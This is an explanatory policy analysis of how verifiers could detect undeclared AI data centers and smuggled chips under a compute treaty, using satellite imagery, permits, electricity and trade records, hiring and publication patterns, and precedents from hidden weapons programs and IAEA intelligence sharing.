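A data center turns almost all of its electricity into heat, and the equipment needed to remove tens of megawatts of heat distinguishes it from a warehouse, which it can otherwise look like. Epoch AI looks for three features together: cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, usually boxes with fans on top; rows of backup generators; and a substation. Cooling is the most informative of these because factories also have substations, and substations vary in appearance. In China, a substation is often inside a plain rectangular building with only the cables showing. At Horinger, builders cleared three zones at the same time, but only two of them later had cooling on the scale that AI chips need.

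The same equipment gives an estimate of size. Epoch's researchers took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on features such as the number and width of its fans. They then calculate:

power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To estimate the power of the whole site, Epoch normally multiplies the result by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. To estimate the number of chips, it divides the power of the computing equipment by the power each chip uses, including its share of the servers and network. Epoch often guesses the chip type from what the owner was acquiring about three months earlier.

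At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. In other comparisons, the model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figure. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned the model on the same reference data. More broadly, Epoch estimates that its figure for computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

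Suppose a verifier estimates that an undeclared building has 13 megawatts of computing equipment, enough for about 13,000 H100-equivalents at a kilowatt each. If that estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the building could hold between 9,300 and 18,200. That range is far too wide to check a declared chip count, but it is enough to show that the building belongs in a register of sites with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents.

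The conversion also depends on which chips a data center uses. Epoch's figures for Horinger imply about 2.1 kilowatts of computing equipment per H100-equivalent, roughly double the figure used here for an H100. At that rate, a hidden 10-megawatt cluster would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. China would therefore have to hide about twice as much heat to carry out the same run, unless it used smuggled Nvidia chips. As chips become more efficient, both parties will be able to fit more computing into a building that satellites miss.

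Permits are a useful second source. Data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, which lists the number of generators and the power each supplies. Operators often install enough generators to cover the site's peak load, so the permit can be used to estimate that load. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch collected six estimates from different kinds of evidence, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. Many governments don't publish permits, however, and companies don't always comply with them. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, where the company had permission for 15.

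Some data centers have no visible cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but a government that cared more about secrecy than efficiency might use it anyway.

Even a good estimate doesn't show who uses the chips or for what. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a Chinese site with 221 megawatts of computing equipment, and says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. This uncertainty matters less under the reference agreement, because a large undeclared cluster is a breach no matter who owns it.

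### How small a site can be

Smaller sites produce weaker signals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment on ordinary buildings in the United States with what data centers of different sizes need.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling visible outside | How common it is elsewhere | Satellite detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10 MW) | Groups of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower | Mostly works |
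| 1,000 (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind | Doubtful |
| 100 (100 kW) | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 43 percent of commercial buildings have similar units | No distinctive exterior |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognizing data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range.

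Other researchers have mostly worked with much larger sites. The Federation of American Scientists confined its study to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may sit in existing buildings without clear visual signs. Epoch warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. Analysts could probably recognize a 10-megawatt data center in an image of the right place, but nobody has shown publicly that they could find one in a country the size of China.

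The limit suits the reference agreement's initial threshold fairly well. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s, which satellites might easily miss, would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. By then the model might be out of date, though each year better algorithms would shorten the time needed to train an equally capable model.

### Electricity records

Electricity use can reveal a data center regardless of what the building looks like. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center draws a high and nearly constant load. A verifier with utility records could rank customers by the ratio of their average load to their peak and examine those near the top. According to Epoch AI, a data center's average consumption is typically only 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, so a site that averages 8 megawatts may be able to draw 10 to 13.

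A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s uses about 69,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. That is too little to notice in national statistics, so a verifier needs the electricity records of individual customers.

Many of those customers will look like data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals among the sites that draw 10 megawatts around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to distinguish because they are also buildings full of processors and fans. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, the look-alikes include hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. At 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers.

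Access is a bigger problem under a treaty. A government that wanted to hide a data center could order the utility to alter its records, and China's main grid companies are state-owned. Images offer a partial check, because a substation's size roughly indicates how much power it can deliver. At Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists compared a new substation with a similar one that the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts and inferred about the same capacity. The utility's announcement broadly confirmed this estimate.

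A violator can also avoid the utility by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively easy at any size, and policies that encourage data centers to bring their own power plants would make it look normal. But gas turbines have exhaust stacks and air filters that are visible from above, which is how the extra turbines at Colossus were discovered. They also need a pipeline or regular fuel deliveries. A violator could hide a data center better at a factory that already has its own power station.

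### Deliberate concealment

All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that verifiers cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They stress that the uncertainty is large and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, well within that range, could finish a training run that the reference agreement forbids in 58 days.

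The simplest way to disguise a data center is probably to put it in an ordinary industrial building. A chemical plant normally has cooling towers, a substation and a steady power load, and its trucks and shift workers wouldn't attract attention. Teague and colleagues think this would be easier to arrange than a data center in a mine. A mine would hide the building, but the heat would still have to leave through ventilation shafts or water. Seismic and acoustic sensors might detect the underground fans and compressors, but only from nearby, so they can confirm suspicions about a site and are little use for searching a whole country.

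Teague and colleagues also examined seabed data centers and found them a comparatively unlikely way to cheat. One that was already running might escape detection completely, but the ships and shipyards needed to build and maintain it would probably reveal it.

### Machine screening and false leads

No team of analysts could inspect every large building in China or the United States by eye, so software would have to screen the satellite images first. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, used labeled images to train image classifiers to recognize data centers. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) applied machine learning to quarterly satellite images from late 2017 to mid-2024 to map solar farms and wind turbines and estimate when each was built. A verifier could use the same approach to list every large building that had appeared, or gained new cooling equipment,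 since the agreement began.

Data centers are harder to identify in satellite images than wind turbines, which look much the same everywhere and which nobody disguises. A classifier for data centers would have to learn from known sites, and most of those in Epoch's database are in the United States. It might do worse in a country that puts its substations indoors, and worse still on a cluster inside a chemical plant, because its training examples would include no such site.

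Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often Clymer's program wrongly flagged ordinary buildings as data centers. For a wide search, that rate matters as much as the share of real sites it finds. Suppose Norland, the invented country with the missing chips, has 100,000 buildings large enough to hold an important cluster, and ten of them are hidden data centers. If a classifier finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings, it produces about 1,000 false leads, and fewer than one lead in a hundred is real.

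Further checks can reduce the number of false leads. In the table, where all the rates are invented, checking electricity records keeps eight in ten of the remaining hidden sites and one in twenty of the false leads. Checking sharper images and permits then keeps nine in ten of the hidden sites still left and one in ten of the false leads.

| After this step | Hidden data centers left | Ordinary buildings left | Chance that a lead is real |
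|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Image classifier | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Electricity records | 7 | 50 | 12% |
| Sharper images and permits | 6 | 5 | 55% |

Eleven buildings are few enough to consider for short-notice visits. But the process has also discarded four of the ten hidden sites, and a site with its own generators would be among the first discarded. It would be safer to use each check to rank the leads rather than discard them, and to look more closely at a few low-ranked ones.

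The table also overstates how well the checks work together, because Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and electricity use as independent signals. The two are related for many look-alikes, such as cold-storage warehouses, which have both large chillers and a steady electricity load. If half the false leads passed the electricity check, Norland's inspectors would still have 500 of them left, along with seven real sites.

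Narrowing the search to fewer buildings would reduce false leads more than slightly improving the classifier. If a tip limited the search to a district with 1,000 large buildings, the same 1 percent error rate would produce about ten false leads, even before anyone checked electricity bills.

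## Tracing hidden capacity through trade, hiring and publications

Such tips can come from the commercial traces of a secret project, which has to buy and ship chips, find a building and hire people to run it. Analysts without access to secrets look for these traces in public or purchasable records, a practice called open-source intelligence. Baker and colleagues rank it, like satellite imagery, as a less robust supplement to their six layers. But it needs nobody's consent and can suggest where to look next.

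| Trace | What an analyst may learn | Innocent explanation | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records | Servers are entering a country | A new commercial data center | Smugglers mislabel goods, and domestic chips cross no border |
| Procurement notices | The buyer, the chip model and the stated purpose | Ordinary research | Secret programs don't publish notices |
| Company registers | Who controls an importer | A complex structure set up for tax reasons | Nominees stand in for the real owners |
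| Spending and permits | Someone is paying for a large building or grid connection | An existing business is expanding | A big budget absorbs the cost, or the state exempts its own projects |
| Job advertisements | The skills an employer needs, and where | The employer rents its chips elsewhere | The program transfers staff or recruits by invitation |
| Affiliations and publications | Specialists are gathering in one place or falling silent | They took private-sector jobs | The program lets its staff keep publishing minor work |

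### Following the hardware

Customs codes cover much more than AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in, but the $304 billion of world imports under that code in 2023 included processors for many other kinds of electronics. Analysts therefore look for shipments whose descriptions name a chip model, or for sudden changes in trade. In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, 366 percent more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* says the increase could reflect Malaysia building its own data centers or smugglers using the country as a route to China.

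Comparing two countries' records, as with Norland's imports, can help to separate these explanations. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling, but part of it could have an innocent explanation. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going, so a Malaysian server sold to China through Singapore may appear in China's figures for this trade but not in Malaysia's.

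This comparison also depends on China keeping honest records. Selling US-restricted chips is not illegal within China (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026), so Chinese customs officers have little reason to hide the chips' arrival. Under the reference agreement, a Chinese government building an undeclared cluster would have a strong reason to hide chip imports.

Other equipment leaves traces too. A large training run needs fast switches to connect its chips, so an order for many switches may reveal more about a cluster's purpose than an order for chips alone. Chipmaking machines matter because a country that makes its own chips doesn't have to import them. One company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could currently build a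 secret factory for leading AI chips. A hidden production line for weaker chips inside a known factory would be harder to rule out. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite restrictions.

Spending is a weaker lead. At about $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million, less than 0.5% of Meta's $72 billion of capital spending in 2025. A mismatch between a company's purchases and its premises is a better lead. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, and that the company could not have stored or used them all. Analysts could look for similar mismatches by comparing an importer's purchases with its building permits and grid connections.

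### Covert Compute

Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to study how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. *Covert Compute*, her study for the Washington research group C4ADS, identified three pathways.

The first route is direct purchase. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The second route is shipment through other countries. Kondi found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third is opaque ownership. Kondi's example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

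The matching starts with product names. For a 2024 investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents for restricted chips and servers that would contain them. Some of the organizations it found were also on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organizations. The 2026 study counted only chips that the documents or trade data mentioned explicitly. This reduces false matches but misses orders that list a server without naming its chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet on the first pathway, reports that buyers also often include restricted chips in large orders with many other products.

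The clearest example in the fact sheet is a contract for four Nvidia A100s, which the United States has barred from export to China since October 2022. The buyer was a state-owned telecommunications institute, and the stated purpose was a "refined communications management platform". C4ADS used corporate records to identify the supplier's parent company and found that the supplier was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. The other three examples are weaker. One is a tender that had not yet led to a contract, and two list networking equipment and a facial recognition server but no specific AI chip.

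Separate reporting supports the general finding. Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista found a procurement notice in which the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on a US export blacklist, recorded buying a server with eight A100 chips. But a recent purchase doesn't prove recent smuggling. When similar purchases were reported in 2024, Neil Sahota, an AI adviser to the United Nations, suggested in IT Brew's *Chinese universities bought banned AI chips* (2024) that the chips might have been obtained before the ban.

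These quantities are also tiny by the standards of the reference agreement. Even if all 56 chips were H100s in a single cluster, they would need more than 140 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. At the same average price, the 50 shipments would amount to about 450 chips, which would need nearly 18 years. Neither group would have to appear in a register that starts at 1,000 H100-equivalents. The first two pathways are good evidence that chips get past export controls, but they don't show that anyone is building a secret cluster.

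Megaspeed is the only case large enough to matter for a forbidden run, and the evidence about it is indirect. Press reports quoted by Epoch AI put its imports at 136,000 or more Nvidia chips, while Nvidia located equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch estimates that the missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a forbidden run in 26 days. The chips might instead be in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't check, and Epoch's model allows that none went to China. The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). The department can establish such a risk without proving that any chips were diverted. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

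Kondi says her findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips, because the procurement records cover only about six months and many documents don't name the chips. That seems right, but no one can tell from the records whether the true volume is twice as high or a thousand times as high.

### Estimating what the records miss

Epoch AI has tried to estimate the total in two ways. The first starts from public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch discounts these for false or exaggerated claims, then scales them up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two gives 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

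The two methods agree, which is some reassurance, though they share several cases. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling gets noticed. Epoch's central guess is a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That uncertainty could easily hide a cluster of 50,000 H100s.

Estimating demand doesn't narrow the total much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the work that Chinese AI systems do and concludes that it needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. If only 20 percent of the country's chips are working at any moment, the total is 2.8 million. The author considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which puts the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. A colleague who counted supply estimated 2.7 million, but the close match depends on the 20 percent assumption.

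### Chips without a known owner

Epoch's count of chip owners can make the problem look worse than it is. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the "other" owners as a mix of smaller known companies and unknowns, and think that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

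Epoch AI estimates total sales mainly from the revenue of Nvidia and other vendors, not by tracking individual chips. It then divides the total among large buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending, and puts the remainder in "other". A chip can therefore be unattributed because no analyst has published an estimate for the company that bought it. Epoch's charts even put Tesla in this category, although Epoch has a confident estimate of what Tesla owns. Some of the chips may not be in a data center yet. Vendors usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that installation can take weeks or months more.

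A chip with a known owner can also be hidden, because the count doesn't show which building it is in or who uses it. A company could put chips it bought openly into an undeclared hall. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million. Epoch's China figure leaves out smuggled chips, so those would be counted under "other" or under whichever company first bought them.

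More recent estimates measure computing capacity instead of counting chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If those five declared their capacity accurately, verifiers could concentrate on the remaining 29 percent. By October Epoch had used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 percent was in China.

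National totals miss chips that a country's companies rent abroad. About a fifth of China's AI computing capacity is rented this way, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A Chinese developer could carry out a forbidden run in Malaysia without any chips entering China. A US rule issued in November 2026 requires a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that give Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing. It also treats data centers that won't answer questions about their customers as potential violators. If the Commerce Department enforces the rule, the United States will learn about customers who don't appear in customs data.

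### Following people

A hidden cluster needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. An employer that advertises for several of them in a town with no declared data center is worth a closer look, though it may only be planning to expand, or its engineers may manage rented chips in another country. Analysts can also compare the affiliations that researchers list in papers, conference programs and professional profiles. One person's move means little, but ten specialists in large-scale training joining the same obscure institute within a few months would be harder to explain. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so they leave fewer of these signs.

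Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where researchers work. A treaty could require the parties to report when researchers change jobs, but outsiders can already follow many of these changes.

The best-known inference from missing publications comes from nuclear physics. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the American journal *Physical Review* their discovery that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In early 1942 Flyorov, an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin in April, urging him to start a Soviet bomb project.

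He was right. American physicists had been withholding fission papers since 1940, at first voluntarily. But he couldn't tell from the missing papers where the work was being done or how far it had got. His letter also wasn't the Soviet government's only warning, since Soviet intelligence had received reports of British bomb research in 1941.

Flyorov's inference worked because the silence was unusual. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, with roughly a hundred papers in 1939, and academic physicists had strong reasons to publish. War work could explain why some of them had stopped, since many had moved to radar, but it was a less convincing explanation for so many people dropping the same promising subject at once.

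A year without papers is more informative when the researcher usually publishes often. In a simple model where a researcher's papers appear at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−*r*). That is about 2 percent for someone who normally publishes four papers a year. For someone who publishes one every two years, it is 61 percent, so a silent year means almost nothing. Even among 1,000 researchers who average four papers a year, about 18 would have a silent year by chance.

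Many AI companies are closer to the second case. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware and the amount of computation used for training, partly for competitive reasons. An analyst could learn very little from further silence by such a company. A researcher who leaves a university to work there may also stop publishing, which from outside looks much the same as joining a secret government program. The reference agreement also allows a developer to keep its methods private as long as it declares the run.

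The method is more useful where people still publish freely, as in universities and at companies such as DeepSeek, which has released model parameters and detailed technical papers. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, analysts would notice within months, but the company might only be protecting its methods, as OpenAI did. Analysts would have a stronger lead if university specialists in linking distant data centers all stopped publishing at once and no company announced that it had hired them. A government that knew the story of Flyorov could avoid leaving even that clue by letting its hidden researchers publish a few old results every year.

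## Learning from hidden weapons programs and sharing intelligence

Governments have hidden projects far bigger than an AI cluster. The table compares how long it took outsiders to get solid evidence of six weapons programs.

| Program | What it hid | For how long | What exposed it | What inspectors had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Uranium enrichment plants | About 9 years, to 1991 | Defeat in war, a defector and satellite images | Work in other buildings at a site they visited |
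| Soviet Union, biological | Development and production of germ weapons | About 14 years, to 1989 | A suspicious epidemic, then a defector | The treaty provided for no inspectors |
| Iran, Natanz | A large enrichment plant | About 2 years, to 2002 | An exile opposition group | The whole site |
| Iran, Fordow | A smaller plant inside a mountain | About 3 years, to 2009 | Western intelligence | The whole site |
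| Syria | A reactor suited to making plutonium | About 6 years, to 2007 | Israeli intelligence | The whole site |
| Libya | Enrichment equipment and a bomb design | About 8 years, to 2003 | Intelligence on its supplier | The purchases |

Routine inspections exposed none of the six hidden weapons programs on the list, and the list leaves out any program that nobody has found. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president publicly disclosed them in 1993.

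Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha nuclear research center, while Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings there. After the Gulf War, a UN resolution gave inspectors much wider rights. In June 1991, with help from a defector and American satellite images, they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Arms Control Today's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* attributes the earlier failure to detect the enrichment work partly to the US government's unwillingness to share its intelligence.

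The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and developed them anyway, largely through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments understood the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

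When exiles revealed Natanz in 2002, Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the site. Its arrangement with the IAEA required a declaration no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI treaty could avoid this loophole by requiring a declaration when construction of a large data center begins.

Syria put plain walls and a roof around its reactor to hide its shape. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images in 2005 but couldn't tell what it was for. Photographs taken inside, which Israel obtained in 2007, showed that it was a reactor. Israel bombed the site that September, and the United States gave the IAEA the evidence only the following April.

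Libya bought the equipment for its nuclear weapons program from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. American and British agencies had been watching the network for years. In October 2003 they had a ship diverted to Italy with centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory on board. Libya, which was already negotiating in secret, renounced the program two months later.

### What carries over to data centers

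Libya is the most encouraging precedent because AI chips also come from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. An intelligence agency with good sources at such a company could learn of a suspicious order before delivery. This method would work less well against a party that made its own chips.

Lessons from finding large weapons sites also apply to AI, including the limitation that Syria's reactor illustrates. A satellite can find an unusual building, but it may take a document or a person to find out what is inside.

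Many people know about a large AI project. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain data centers, who could also reveal a violation. But the Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people and remained largely secret until one well-placed man defected. Baker and colleagues accept that a violator could use a small, carefully vetted group, and that AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

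Nuclear work leaves physical traces that computing does not. Syria cleared the bombed site and built over it, yet IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium there in June 2008. A violator could move the chips from a hidden data center to a declared one, and no sample from the empty hall would show what the chips had computed. Violations are also hard to detect when the equipment has legitimate uses, and in this respect the Soviet biological weapons program is a closer match for AI than any of the nuclear programs. The fermenters that grow germs for weapons also grow them for vaccines, and the chips that train a forbidden model can run a permitted one for customers the next day.

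The biggest difference is that a violator could finish a forbidden AI training run faster than a bomb. Natanz stayed secret for about two years, and Iran was still far from having a bomb when the exiles exposed it. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s would need only 19 months for a forbidden run, and a cluster of 50,000 would need only 58 days. An AI inspectorate that matched the best detection time in the table would be too late in both cases. By then, the violator could also have copied the finished model to other sites, so closing the data center would not undo the violation.

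### The false case against Iraq

Intelligence agencies can also report weapons programs that don't exist. In 2002 and early 2003, the American and British governments said that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and had revived its nuclear program. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program. Analysts remembered what they had missed in Iraq before 1991, and many took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well.

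They had some reason to doubt that conclusion. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs before he defected. According to a transcript discussed by Democracy Now!, he told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. Shortly before the war, the CIA dismissed Newsweek's report of his statement as untrue.

Much of the case against Iraq depended on a few weak sources. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, was the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories. German intelligence refused to let the Americans question him directly, and he later admitted that he had lied. Several governments had reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. When the IAEA finally obtained the letters behind these reports, its staff quickly saw they were forged. One carried the signature of a foreign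 minister who had left office more than a decade before the letter's date. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, concluded that the intelligence about revived nuclear work was not genuine. According to *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012), ElBaradei and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize partly for that judgment.

The forged letters show why an inspectorate should ask whether two reports have a common origin. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain warehouse in Norland is a hidden data center. An intelligence agency then sends it a report that would be five times as likely if the suspicion were true as if it were false, which raises the chance to 36 percent. A second, independent report of the same quality from another agency would raise it to 74 percent, but if both agencies had heard from the same engineer, it should stay at 36 percent. But agencies protect their sources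 by concealing the information the inspectorate needs to tell these cases apart.

### How a state passes on intelligence

The IAEA's governing board first considered intelligence of this kind in 1993, in a dispute with North Korea. In May 1992 North Korea had declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from a single operation in 1990. The agency's analyses pointed to several operations (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). North Korea had let inspectors wipe surfaces for samples, apparently without knowing how much new laboratory methods could reveal.

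The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Inspectors could use waste from plutonium production to work out how much plutonium North Korea had actually made. According to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, the IAEA compared the images with a waste site in Iraq because both countries had received their designs from the Soviet Union.

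In February 1993 the agency's director, Hans Blix, asked the board to support a visit. His staff presented the discrepancies and showed the members images of the waste area before and after North Korea covered it with earth, grass and trees. The board backed the request within days, but North Korea refused access.

A participant quoted by PNNL considers the precedent more important than the vote. The board had previously held that the agency should not use information that some states could not provide, which in practice ruled out spy-satellite images. After the meeting, everyone understood that the agency would routinely accept outside information.

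The images persuaded the board partly because they matched evidence the agency had gathered itself. An AI inspectorate could similarly give more weight to a tip about a hidden data center if the country's chip balance already had a large unexplained gap.

States rarely share everything they know. Hibbs explains that a government may reduce the quality of a photograph before sharing it, to hide what its satellites can do, which makes the photograph harder to authenticate. For data centers, a state can often avoid this problem by giving the inspectorate a location and letting it buy its own satellite image.

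Suppose an American agency intercepts messages suggesting that a chemical plant in Norland contains 12,000 H100 chips. It could tell the inspectorate the plant's coordinates, the estimated number of chips and roughly when they arrived, while keeping the messages secret. The inspectorate would order a thermal image, compare the plant's cooling equipment with its normal needs, and check trade records. It would then question Norland in private. Norland might reply with invoices for a new production line that explains the extra heat. If its answer didn't fit the evidence, the head of the inspectorate would take the case to the governing board, where Norland could respond before the members voted on a visit.

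This procedure would need strict deadlines. Blix formally requested access on 9 February 1993, according to an IAEA record. The board found North Korea in breach on 1 April, 51 days later, although the agency had known about the discrepancies since the previous summer. A forbidden run would take 241 days on the 12,000 chips in Norland, but a cluster of 50,000 could almost finish one in 51 days.

An accused state may attack the source as well as the claim. North Korea said in a statement published by the IAEA that the United States had "masterminded" the actions of the agency's board. Iran later refused to answer questions based on documents that it called fabrications. It held that merely forwarding such papers did not oblige it to consider the agency's requests, according to a quotation in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*.

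Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, answered such criticism by saying that the IAEA took no information "at face value" (quoted by Crisis Group), meaning that it compared outside claims with its other evidence. In 2018, for example, Israel publicly named a warehouse in Tehran as a secret nuclear store. *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* (Hibbs 2020) reports that the IAEA analyzed six samples from an Iranian site in 2019 and found evidence that Iran had not declared all of its processed uranium. Iran could still dispute how the uranium got there, but it could no longer say that all the evidence came from its enemies.

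### Espionage through UN inspections

In the 1990s, information also flowed the other way, from inspectors to intelligence agencies. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraqi security forces were moving material and documents ahead of its visits, so the inspectors began listening to the forces' radio traffic. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors recorded coded messages with commercial equipment and had the recordings taken to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis.

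The same security forces protected Saddam Hussein, so the messages also contained information about him. Scott Ritter, who led the UN team on Iraqi concealment, told the Global Policy Forum's source that his team discarded anything about Hussein's personal safety. He said the United States took over the operation in March 1998. After that, a device sent intercepted messages directly to the US National Security Agency. American officials passed only some of the results back to UNSCOM, according to reporting cited in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*.

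A separate American operation was harder to defend. Gellman (1999) reported that for three years US agencies had placed agents and listening equipment in UN teams without UNSCOM's knowledge. American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed for the inspectors, to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task of finding banned weapons. The White House said that everything it did supported UNSCOM, but CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that its spokesman would not discuss whether the inspectors had been told.

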